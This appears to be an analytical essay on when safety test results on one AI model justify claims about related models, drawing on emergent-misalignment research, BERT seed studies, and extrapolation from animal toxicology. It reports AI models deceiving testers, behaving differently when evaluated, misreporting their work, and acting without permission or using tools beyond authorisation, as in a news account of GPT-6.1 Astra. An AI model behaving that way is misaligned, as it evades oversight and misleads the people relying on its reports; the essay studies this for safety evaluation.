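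The calculation also assumes random draws, but no tester has a random sample. Developers decide which models to train, finish and release, and a model that does badly in private tests may never reach an outside tester. The sample also can't include next year's models. If all five siblings descend from one base model, they are five draws from the models derived from that base but only one draw from the bases that the company might train. In that case, the first row of the table applies to the widest claim about Heron, which covers any base trained by the same method.

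These limits are weak because they are derived without assuming that the models are alike. If Heron's developer could show that the sibling models match in the relevant ways, as a car maker can with its cars, testing one might be enough. The claim about the class therefore depends mostly on how well the developer can show that the models are alike.

### One model, many classes

Suppose the company fine-tunes Heron for hospitals and calls the result Heron Med. Two of the company's 40 earlier models turned out bad (5%), as did four of eight models that customers had fine-tuned from Heron (50%) and 20 of 100 models of about the same ability from all developers (20%). Heron Med belongs to all three groups, so its chance of being bad could be any of these figures. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't settle which one to use, because that group contains only Heron Med, which has no record yet.

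Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it affect all the main accounts of probability, not just the one that defines probability as frequency in a group. He answers that every probability is relative to some condition, so there is no single correct chance that Heron Med is bad. He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which condition to use when making a decision.

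Roth and Tolbert (2025) are more hopeful in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. They distinguish estimating one individual's probability from making predictions about many individuals at once, and argue that scale helps to mitigate the reference class problem. This might help a website that hosts thousands of fine-tuned models, but it is less obviously useful to a regulator who has to judge one company's next flagship model.

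Testers have to choose which property to extend to a group of models, as well as the group itself. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both words equally well. But an emerald first examined after the date would have to be blue to be grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* says that learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which can be extended from observed cases to new ones, from predicates that can't.

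It is reasonable to suspect that some grue-like predicates apply to AI models, whereas nobody seriously believes that emeralds are grue. If five small models admit their mistakes, that fits both "honest" and "honest when small and deceptive when large", and behaviour might really change with size. Ben's worry about evaluation awareness has the same form, because "honest in tests and deceptive at work" fits every clean test result as well as "honest" does.

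Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. He argued that "green" is the better predicate because people have used it successfully in many past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Even if it did, it would help little here, because words like "aligned" have a short record of successful predictions about AI models.

Another approach looks for a reason to generalize in the objects themselves. *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) explains that if every tested sample of copper conducts electricity, we can expect the next one to conduct too, presumably because samples of copper form a genuine natural kind. Boyd (1991), discussing John Locke in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, states the underlying condition. If the observed members of a kind have some power because of their hidden structure,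 we have reason to expect it in the others only if we have reason to think that their structure is relevantly similar. If people drew the kind's boundaries arbitrarily, we have no reason to think so, and even a guess about the next member is unsupported.

There are at least five common ways of drawing the boundaries of a class of AI models:

| Class defined by | What its members share | What can still differ |
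|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layout of the network | The training data, and so almost all behaviour |
| Base model | The parameters at the end of pretraining | All later training |
| Training procedure | Data, rewards and settings | Chance events, such as the order of the examples |
| Training compute | The amount of calculation spent on training | What the model learned from it |
| Capability | Scores on tests of ability | What the model does with its ability |

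Boyd holds that people discover the right definition of a kind, and that it depends on the causes of the property they want to predict. The best class for one safety claim may therefore be useless for another. Whether a model can plan a chemical synthesis plausibly depends on its data and compute, so a test of one large model might be evidence about others of the same size. Whether it admits its mistakes plausibly depends more on post-training, which a compute figure doesn't measure. Both are guesses until someone measures how much each property varies within the class.

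Boyd was answering the philosopher Ian Hacking, who objected that social categories are unlike natural kinds because people change in response to how others classify them. Boyd thought such categories could still support induction. Classes of AI models have a similar weakness, because developers respond to classification. If a regulator exempts models trained with less than a certain amount of compute, developers have a reason to make models below that threshold as capable as they can. Test results on last year's exempt models may then not hold for this year's.

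### A hundred copies of BERT

Models that share a base model and a training procedure form about as narrow a class as possible. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much models can vary within such a class. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of a small output layer and in the order of the training examples.

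The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples, and on 72% of the examples all 100 copies were right or all 100 were wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used a second set of sentence pairs, designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the two sentences share their words will answer that it does. On pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies, while guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy was fairly consistent in five of the second set's six main categories. Almost all the variation was in the sixth, where the two sentences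 share their words but the first does not imply the second.

A tester who had picked one copy at random would have learned the ordinary accuracy of the other 99 to within about a percentage point, but very little about how they handled swapped subjects and objects. The tester could not have told from the ordinary scores that the copies differed in this way.

Later researchers found that the copies had learned two different methods, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes. The copies that coped with the misleading sentences used the grammar of the sentence, while those that failed treated it more or less as a bag of words. If training is pictured as a walk downhill through a landscape in which height stands for error, the two groups had ended up in different valleys. The paper credits the valley result to Juneja and colleagues,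 who found that sorting the copies by valley gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by score. By Boyd's condition, the 100 copies did not form a single kind for this property, although they shared a base, a dataset and a procedure.

Some of the variation between copies of a model is luck in which questions the test happens to contain. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separated this luck from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated figure for unlimited new data from the same source was only 0.21 points, so almost all of the variation was luck. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its copies really did differ in quality. The variance (the squared standard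 deviation) due to real differences was about 100 times as large for the larger model. This is one task and one pair of models, but it is a reason not to assume that copies of a larger model are more alike.

### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. If the developer checks only the held-out score, the procedure does not favour models that will behave well in other settings. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices.

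They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. In one study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons drew around suspicious spots. The marks were a good clue in the training pictures but would be missing in real use. Any model that fits such data well will rely on the same clue, so a test on one sibling can expose a fault in all of them. Underspecification is worse for claims about a class, because one sibling may have a fault that another lacks.

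To find out how common the problem is, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices of this kind, confirmed that their held-out scores matched, and compared them on stress tests. They tested production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found evidence of underspecification in all of them.

Their stress tests came in three forms, and a tester could adapt each one for Heron's siblings. A stratified test compares subgroups, such as requests in English and requests in Welsh. A shifted test changes the source of the inputs, perhaps by sending requests through a tool that wasn't used in training. A contrastive test changes one detail of a request and checks whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. If the siblings give widely different results, the company can't base a claim about the class on any one of them.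 If they agree, the claim gains some support, but only for the kinds of behaviour that the tests cover, and the evidence still comes from only five siblings.

It is unclear how far these results apply to modern language models, because the older models were far smaller and most of them picked from a short list of answers instead of writing text. McCoy and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, so all the variation they found came from that stage. Pretraining a frontier model 100 times would be enormously expensive, but fine-tuning is cheaper, and a developer could afford to repeat it at least a few times. A developer who wants to claim that its post-training method reliably produces honest models could run the method five or ten times and publish how much the results varied.

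### Fine-tuned and quantised copies

A company that claims every model derived from Heron is safe has to allow for training it will never see. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes Heron on its own code, which is full of security holes. The new model will probably write insecure code. More surprisingly, it may also give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code can have this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Later work produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music.

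In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how far the damage spreads. They tested 12 combinations of six open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, and four harmful datasets. For each combination, they recorded the original model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes text) on the harmful data and on 822 ordinary user prompts. They measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the centre of those for the harmful data, then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

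The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the harmful data. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the calculation averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and used the layer that gave the best result, although the pattern appeared across many layers. GPT-5.4's scores also agreed only moderately with human scores, with a correlation of about 0.6 over 200 answers.

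The effect makes it hard to choose tests for a derived model. A model that gives harmful answers to some questions could show almost no problems on a safety test whose questions are all far from the fine-tuning data. The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. In every model and dataset they tried, changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers, by 52.5% on average. Two customers could therefore fine-tune Heron on the same bad information in different formats and get models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

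Instructing the original Heron to play an evil character may not show testers how a badly fine-tuned copy would behave. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, Li and colleagues found that evilness always fell with distance from the fine-tuning data. When they instead gave the original models an evil system prompt, they found no consistent pattern. The correlation between evilness and distance was −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma, so Gemma's response to the prompt did not predict the behaviour of either fine-tuned model.

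Quantised copies seem like an easier case. Quantising a model means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The copy has had the same training as the original and belongs to the same class under all five definitions, or nearly all if the rounding makes it less capable. But the rounding slightly changes almost every parameter, which could affect rare failures. An equal score on a standard benchmark wouldn't rule this out, just as equal scores on ordinary sentences didn't rule out differences between the copies of BERT. The copy already exists and is cheap to run, though, so the company can test it directly instead of relying on its resemblance to the original.

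### A common direction for misalignment?

Testing each copy can't cover copies that don't exist yet. Someone defending a claim about all of Heron's derivatives could reply that the argument so far ignores models' internals. Copper conducts because of its structure, and researchers can examine a model's internal structure too. If every misaligned derivative goes wrong through the same internal mechanism, a monitor for that mechanism, tested on a few of them, should work on the rest.

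In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported something that looked like such a mechanism, using a method that Li and colleagues describe. A model's activations at a given layer are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Soligo and colleagues averaged activations from a fine-tuned model and took the difference between two averages, which gave them a direction in this space that corresponded to misalignment. Pushing a model's activations along this direction could make its answers more misaligned, and removing the direction's contribution, which researchers call ablating the direction, could make them less so.

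They then used cosine similarity to compare arrows from models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. Cosine similarity is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Most similarities were above 0.8. The researchers concluded that models which become misaligned after fine-tuning on different data converge on the same internal representation.

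Li and colleagues suspected that the datasets had been too much alike. The three that most of this work used, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, all consist of people asking for advice. So they extracted directions from models trained on data in other formats:

| Base model | Data behind the two directions | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
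| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Similarities were again high for pairs of datasets written as advice or chat, so the earlier finding held for the kinds of data Soligo and colleagues had tested, but it did not extend to the wider class. Even the same medical content gave a noticeably different direction when written as code.

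A second experiment tested whether the difference matters in practice. An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction cut this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model, which had the same base, raised it from 4.48% to 15.28%. A company that had developed this treatment on the insecure-code model and applied it to the medical-advice model would have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

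That result comes from one base model, one pair of datasets and a set of only eight questions, so it can't show how often such a treatment would backfire. But it takes only one counterexample to refute the claim that a direction always transfers, and this one came from two derivatives of the same base. (All these models had their faults planted by researchers, and whether they resemble models that go wrong in ordinary training is a separate question.)

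A different shared mechanism could still exist. Li and colleagues offer one candidate, the link between distance and evilness, which appeared in all 12 of their combinations. To use it, a developer has to know what data went into the fine-tuning, and Heron's developer won't know that about models made by strangers. The link also fails for small changes in wording. Paraphrasing a question or adding random tokens to the end of it could change evilness a great deal, but the correlation with distance was never stronger than −0.23. A new direction that Li and colleagues fitted for this purpose did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but they fitted it to the fine-tuned model's own evilness scores on the 822 prompts. A tester would therefore have to test a derivative before using this method to predict its behaviour.

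Li and colleagues also studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. They left open whether the same rules hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also rely on similarity between models when they treat a new version as a small change to the old one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September 2026, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). An improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI said on 28 September that it had shelved the release.

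Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work.

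These two models would count as closely related under most of the definitions in the table of classes. They came from the same developer about a month apart, and a regulator who approved models by product line would probably have grouped them together. Yet the newer one was worse at staying within limits, though better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. Jain said that an agent that pushes through obstacles is harder to keep within its permitted scope. That is a plausible reason why a good result might not hold after an upgrade, but OpenAI has yet to investigate what caused the regression.

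The case is limited as evidence because Rai, Mint and Digital Trends all draw on one Wall Street Journal report, and none of the three gives failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was. Mint also notes that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, so its release doesn't mean it had a clean record. Someone who followed that trend instead of treating the release as a pass might have been less surprised by what came next.

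OpenAI found the decline because it tested the new model directly. An outside researcher judging the GPT-6 family at the end of September could have tested Astra, Sol and Luna, but not GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not among the public models because it had done badly.

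## What justifies reasoning from a reference case to a different system?

Toxicologists, like outsiders judging GPT-6.1 Astra, often can't test the system they care about. They can't ethically give people a suspected poison, so they give it to rats and try to infer how it would affect people. Philosophers have studied when this kind of reasoning works, and much of what they found applies to AI models.

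### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose Heron's developer also makes a much smaller model called Wren. Testers have studied Wren thoroughly and are confident that it never hides its mistakes from users. They want to conclude the same about Heron, but they can do so only if whatever prevents Wren from hiding its mistakes also works in Heron. To check this, they must find out what makes Heron admit or hide its mistakes. But once they know that, they know whether Heron hides its mistakes and no longer need the evidence from Wren.

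The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about reasoning from one population to another in biology and social science. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott restates it by asking what justifies the inference if researchers haven't confirmed the result in the target, and what use the reference case is if they have.

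Researchers use reference cases because they can't fully study the target. To avoid circularity, they have to show that the reference case is suitable without needing to know so much about the target that they could answer the question directly. *Models and mechanisms* adds that an inference from animals to people has to be justified even when the two differ in ways that affect the result.

### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

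The simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to carry a result over to the target unless there is a reason not to. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, gives parachutes as an example where this works, because they prevent injuries so effectively that differences in how fragile people's bones are hardly matter. For most claims, though, the rule is a poor guide. If any difference between the two systems counts as a reason for caution, the rule never allows an inference, because there is always some difference. If only compelling reasons count, it allows many bad inferences. Trott points out that the rule also makes inferences easier to justify for someone who knows little about either system, since they will know of few differences between them.

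Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces in spoiled food. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. Simple induction from rats therefore suggests that aflatoxins are dangerous to people, while induction from mice suggests that they aren't. People who had eaten aflatoxins did get liver cancer more often, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer, and nobody could ethically run an experiment to separate the two.

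Researchers compared how mice, rats and people metabolize aflatoxin. The first phase was similar in all three, though somewhat faster in mice. In the second phase, mice broke down the poison very effectively, but rats and people did not. In rat liver cells, the remaining poison bound to the DNA, and those cells had unusually many mutations of one particular kind. Human cells in a laboratory dish developed the same kind of mutation. The researchers concluded that the rat was a better guide to people than the mouse, although they had never given anyone aflatoxin or followed the whole process in a living person.

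The human cells also had more of this DNA damage than the rat cells, which suggests that the effect in people is at least as large as in rats. Trott notes that a sceptic could object to this inference because the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so the difference in damage may be due to the setting rather than the species.

### Comparing only the stages that matter

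Steel calls the method comparative process tracing. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, describes it with a chain of causes like this one:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

C is eating aflatoxin, Y is cancer, and Z and E are stages in the body between them, with Z before E. Researchers work out the whole chain in rats and ask where people are most likely to differ. Suppose they suspect only Z and E. If C can affect Y only through E, they can skip Z and check whether exposure to C changes E in human cells. If it does, the earlier stages either work the same way in people or differ in ways that don't matter. If the link from E to Y is also similar in people, the researchers can conclude that aflatoxin contributes to cancer in people without having observed this directly.

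The method escapes the circle because it needs only a few facts about the target, although Khosrowi mentions that Reiss has questioned whether the aflatoxin research escaped it. Researchers still have to know the mechanism in the reference case well and have good reasons for their view of where the target might differ. They also have to assume that different paths from cause to effect don't work against each other. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that Steel's formal result depends on this assumption. That result supports only the conclusion that the cause raises the chance of the effect in at least some members of the target population, not by how much.

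A reference case can mislead when the target has a mechanism that the reference case lacks. This happened in a drug trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activated immune cells through a receptor called CD28. Researchers first tested it on monkeys, whose receptor was identical to the human one in the part outside the cell, and found a dose that did no harm. They then gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of that dose, and the volunteers' immune systems began attacking their own organs. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* reports that this likely happened because one type of human immune cell carries the receptor and its counterpart in monkeys doesn't, which gave the drug an additional way to act in people.

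A second mechanism may cancel, reverse or amplify the effect of the first, so understanding one of them perfectly isn't enough to predict the overall result. Pharmacologists call this general problem masking. Heron, for example, might share the mechanism that makes Wren admit mistakes but also be able to recognise when nobody will check its work, which could change that mechanism's effect.

### Statins in rats, dogs and yeast

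Reference cases can also make something useful look useless. In 1972 Akira Endo and his colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated compactin, the first statin, which blocks an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol. It had almost no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and Sankyo largely gave up on it. Endo continued and found that the rats' livers responded to the drug by making more of the enzyme, which cancelled the effect. He predicted that compactin would work in species that don't compensate in this way, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Large randomised trials have since shown that statins work, and doctors now prescribe them widely.

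Nobody had shown that rats were a suitable reference case for this drug, so the failure in rats was weak evidence about people. Similarly, a safety method that fails on Wren may work on Heron. The developer needs to justify extending a failure from one model to the other, just as it would for a success.

When researchers can't examine the mechanism in the target species, they sometimes reason from common descent. If several related species have a trait, researchers infer that their common ancestor had it too. If evidence shows that the target species descends from the same ancestor, they conclude that it probably has the trait as well. This argument depends on the fact that evolution can change an inherited trait only in small steps, each of which has to leave a living organism. Two species that inherited a mechanism from a common ancestor are therefore likely to have more similar versions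 of it than two species that evolved it separately.

This reasoning justifies using even yeast to study statins. Yeast has no blood, but it has a chemical pathway corresponding to the one people use to make cholesterol, with two versions of the gene for the enzyme that statins block. Maciejak and colleagues tested four statins on yeast, including a strain given the human gene. They found that the cells compensated by increasing the activity of many other genes, and comparison with human cell cultures supported this. The result helps to identify possible side effects inside cells. But common descent best supports inferences about the parts of a mechanism, and it can rarely rule out masking in a whole person.

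Another strategy is to look for results that hold across very different reference cases. In 1913 Anitschkow reported that rabbits on a high-cholesterol diet developed atherosclerosis, a thickening and hardening of the artery walls. Other researchers then found the same in several other species. They didn't know enough about the disease to compare its mechanism in animals and people. However, each species differs from people in its own way, and it would be a strange coincidence if all those differences led to the same wrong answer. A better explanation was that the species shared a mechanism, which people probably had too.

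In this strategy, called robustness analysis, the variety of the species matters more than their number. Testing ten strains of mouse that all break down aflatoxin adds little to testing one. Researchers can also learn which masking mechanisms to look for in people by explaining exceptions, such as rats and dogs, which did not readily develop atherosclerosis from cholesterol. If nobody knows anything about the mechanisms, agreement among species doesn't rule out masking.

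Dogs were a poor reference case for the link between cholesterol and atherosclerosis, but a good one for the effect of compactin. Researchers therefore have to show, for each claim, that a species or an AI model is a suitable reference case. For much the same reason, the best class of models depends on the property someone wants to predict.

### Are the differences always too great?

Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued in *Brute Science*, a critique of animal experiments, that animals always differ from people in ways that affect the results, so experimenters can't justify any inference from animals to people. Reiss explains that anyone who requires a reference case to be similar in *all* relevant respects will find this conclusion hard to avoid. If an animal met that standard, researchers would have the same ethical reasons not to experiment on it as on a person.

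Steel answers that the standard is too strict. Mice and people also metabolise aflatoxin similarly in the first phase, but rats were a better guide to people than mice were, despite many differences between rats and people. A difference matters only if it would change whether the claim is true of the target, so more differences matter when the claim is more ambitious. The claim that aflatoxin causes some cancers in people can still be true despite differences that would ruin an estimate of how many it causes.

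Howick and colleagues raised a related objection about medicine, arguing that biological mechanisms are so complex that researchers can't tell when they understand one well enough to extrapolate. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* replies that the problem is serious for outcomes in the whole body, but much less so for claims about a single part, such as whether a drug will bind to its target. Researchers also don't have to predict an effect from the mechanism alone, because they have already observed it in an animal.

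These replies answer the claim that extrapolation never works, but they support warnings of danger better than claims of safety. To show that aflatoxin is dangerous, researchers needed to find only one working path from the poison to cancer. The monkey tests of TGN1412 were meant to support a safety claim, which is true only if *no* path leads to serious harm, including paths that the monkeys didn't have. The claim that Heron will never hide a mistake is also a safety claim, so it is harder to support than a warning. Testers have good reason to worry about Heron if they find that Wren hides mistakes and that Heron shares the relevant mechanism, but finding that Wren is honest gives them much weaker reason to be reassured about Heron.

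### Reweighting subgroup results

None of these strategies produces a failure rate. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can transfer a measured effect from one population to another, and how to adjust it. In its simplest form, their transport formula is a weighted average:

P\*(failure) = Σ P(failure | z) × P\*(z)

Here z is a subgroup of cases, P(failure | z) is the failure rate testers measured in that subgroup of the reference case, and P\*(z) is the subgroup's share of the target's use. The symbol Σ means the sum over all subgroups.

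Suppose Wren fails in 0.1% of ordinary chats and in 2% of tasks in which it uses tools. The overall rate then depends on how people use it:

| Share of chat | Share of tool use | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% | 0.29% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 2% | 1.24% |

The overall rate more than quadruples even though Wren has become no worse at either kind of task. If the developer tested Wren on the first mix of tasks and customers use it for the second, the formula corrects for the difference. This is an easy way to handle an operational profile that differs from the test mix, as long as the developer knows how people use the product and has chosen subgroups that capture the important differences.

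Applying the same calculation to Heron assumes that Heron, like Wren, fails in 0.1% of chats and 2% of tool tasks. If 60% of Heron's work will involve tools, the predicted failure rate is 1.24%. But the two models may not behave alike. If Heron instead fails in 6% of tool tasks, its overall rate is 3.64%, about three times the prediction. Testers can check the assumption by measuring Heron's failure rate in each subgroup, but then they would no longer need Wren's rates.

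Khosrowi criticizes economists who reweight results from one population to predict a policy's effects in another. He says populations can differ in the amount of some factor, the strength of its influence, or how the causes are connected. For example, smaller classes may help pupils more when teachers are good, so a researcher could adjust the expected benefit for a district with worse teachers. But extra lessons might improve pupils' results in one place and worsen them in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need help. A researcher who knows only how many pupils take extra lessons in the second place can't tell that the effect has changed direction.

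Reweighting corrects only for differences in how common certain characteristics are in the two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory makes this limit explicit by requiring researchers to supply a diagram of where the populations might differ. Researchers can then derive which results transfer from one to the other. The mathematics is sound, but it can't show whether the diagram is right.

### Predicting what hasn't happened yet

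Khosrowi doubts that process tracing can supply the missing knowledge in most cases that interest economists. When researchers studied aflatoxin, people had already eaten it and some had developed cancer. The researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxin was one of the causes, and they had health records to work with. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, the cause hasn't yet occurred in the target, so it has left no traces there.

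In his example, free insecticide-treated bed nets have reduced malaria in one population, and a government wants to know if they will do the same in another. The nets work only if people hang them up properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing instead. Existing data from the second population can't show how people there will use the nets, because nobody has one yet. The government could hand out some nets to find out, but that would be the experiment it had hoped to avoid.

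Khosrowi objects mainly to relying on existing statistics, and he suggests other kinds of evidence. Researchers could catch local mosquitoes and check whether the insecticide kills them. They could also ask people what they would do with a net, although people may overestimate their diligence or have reasons to give a false answer.

Safety claims about a new AI model are usually predictions too. If nobody has given Heron access to a bank's payment system, records of its past use won't show what it would do with that access. But testers can do more with a model than economists can with a village. They can build a mock payment system, leave a password where Heron will find it, and run the test a thousand times. For an AI model, Khosrowi's objection is therefore strongest where testers can't build a convincing mock-up, or where the model behaves differently because it recognises one. Testers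 can also ask Heron what it would do, but a model that would misuse the access might well lie about it.

### Should the argument start with the reference case at all?

Reiss thinks the discussion of external validity starts from the wrong question. Researchers usually ask first what they can establish in a controlled experiment, and only then whether the result holds for other systems. He argues that this order makes sense only if you believe experiments are so much more reliable than other methods that it is worth experimenting on a system other than the one you want to understand. He thinks real experiments don't deserve that much trust. In clinical trials, patients guess which treatment they are getting, drop out or share their pills, and researchers need plenty of background knowledge to judge whether any of this has distorted the result.

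He supports the argument with a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a claim about the target is true after the best available direct study. Let q be the probability that the corresponding claim is true of the reference case after an experiment on it, and r the probability that the claim carries over to the target. If researchers have to choose, they should prefer the reference case only when

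r × q > p.

Reasoning from a reference case involves two uncertain steps, so both have to be quite reliable. For example, if p is 0.7 and r is 0.85, q has to be above about 0.82.

The rule is a little too strict, because a claim can be true of the target even if it is false of the reference case. Suppose q is 0.82, r is 0.85, and the claim has a 30% chance of being true of the target when it is false of the reference case. The probability that it is true of the target is then 0.82 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.3, or about 0.75, not 0.70. Researchers can also use both kinds of evidence. Still, the rule shows where reference evidence is most useful. Direct tests of whether Heron gets sums right are reliable, so reference evidence adds little. If direct tests reveal little, perhaps because Heron recognises them or the harm is too serious to risk in a test, p is low and even a mediocre reference case may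 help.

Reiss would start with a claim about the target and ask what evidence to expect if it were true. Animal experiments can then provide evidence about people even if no one has shown that the animals resemble them. For instance, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has observed that every known human carcinogen that researchers have studied adequately in animals causes cancer in at least one species. So if a new substance causes cancer in people, it should do so in some animal too. Finding such an animal supports the claim about people, though not by much. If half of all substances that are harmless to people cause cancer in some animal, a positive result only doubles the odds that the new substance causes cancer in people.

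Researchers can also use animal experiments to learn what to look for in people. Mice and rats exposed to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics, developed angiosarcoma of the liver. Researchers later found the same cancer in people exposed to it. Angiosarcoma is so rare that other causes could hardly explain the link. The case for harm to people therefore rested on human evidence, although the animal experiments had shown what kind of evidence to collect.

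This is good advice for AI testers. A fault in Wren can suggest a specific test for Heron, and the result of that test is direct evidence about Heron. But Reiss doesn't avoid extrapolation entirely. The IARC's rule is itself a generalisation from known carcinogens to new ones, and someone has to justify applying it. He accepts that animal evidence sometimes helps to justify a conclusion about people, and that stronger rules of this kind would let it do so more often. AI testers don't yet have even the weaker rule. To get one, they would need a record of models that caused serious harm in use, with each model's earlier test results. If every such model had failed at least one test in some suite, passing the whole suite would be much stronger evidence of safety than it is now.

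### What would each strategy need for language models?

Simple induction needs a track record. Developers could build one by using each model's results to predict the next model's, recording the predictions before testing, and counting how many come true. That would give a rough estimate of Reiss's r for each kind of claim. A developer might find, for example, that results on factual accuracy usually carry over but results on deception often don't. The record would cover only differences of the size the developer had already tested, so it wouldn't justify reasoning from Wren to a model a thousand times larger.

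Comparative process tracing needs a way to say that two models share a mechanism. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that researchers who study the insides of language models have no clear principles for deciding this. He proposes five respects in which parts of two models might correspond:

- function: they do the same job;
- development: they appear at about the same point in training;
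- position: they sit at a similar depth in the network;
- relations: they interact with other parts in similar ways;
- configuration: they correspond to similar regions or structures among the model's parameters.

To justify reasoning from a reference case to a different system, the relevant parts of the two must at least have matching functions. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives the example of a part that, when disabled, changes each model's behaviour in a similar way.

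Trott tested two of the five on a very simple mechanism, attention heads that concentrate on the immediately preceding token. Attention heads are the components of a language model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. He looked for these heads in Pythia, a family of small open models, using four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and nine training runs of each size with different random seeds.

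The heads appeared at almost the same time in all of them, after about 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. He compared how this kind of attention developed during training in each pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and became more specialised. Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest models, for instance, they tended to form in the third layer in some runs and in the fourth in others.

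A monitor that reads a particular layer of one model might therefore be reading the wrong layer in another, even if both came from the same training recipe. The regular timing is more encouraging, but Trott deliberately chose an easy case. He measured only the heads' attention patterns, not what the heads contribute to the model's output. Nobody knows whether the mechanisms behind honesty or deception develop as predictably. The emergent misalignment results give reason for doubt, since removing a direction taken from one Olmo derivative made another derivative of the same base worse.

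It is also hard to find a stage like E in language models, one through which every influence has to pass. In the usual design, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers can read, so information can bypass almost any single component. All influences come together in the text the model produces, but comparing models at that stage means testing Heron's behavior, which gives direct evidence. Process tracing saves work only if researchers can find an earlier stage that reliably determines whether the model will be honest, and can inspect that stage in Heron.

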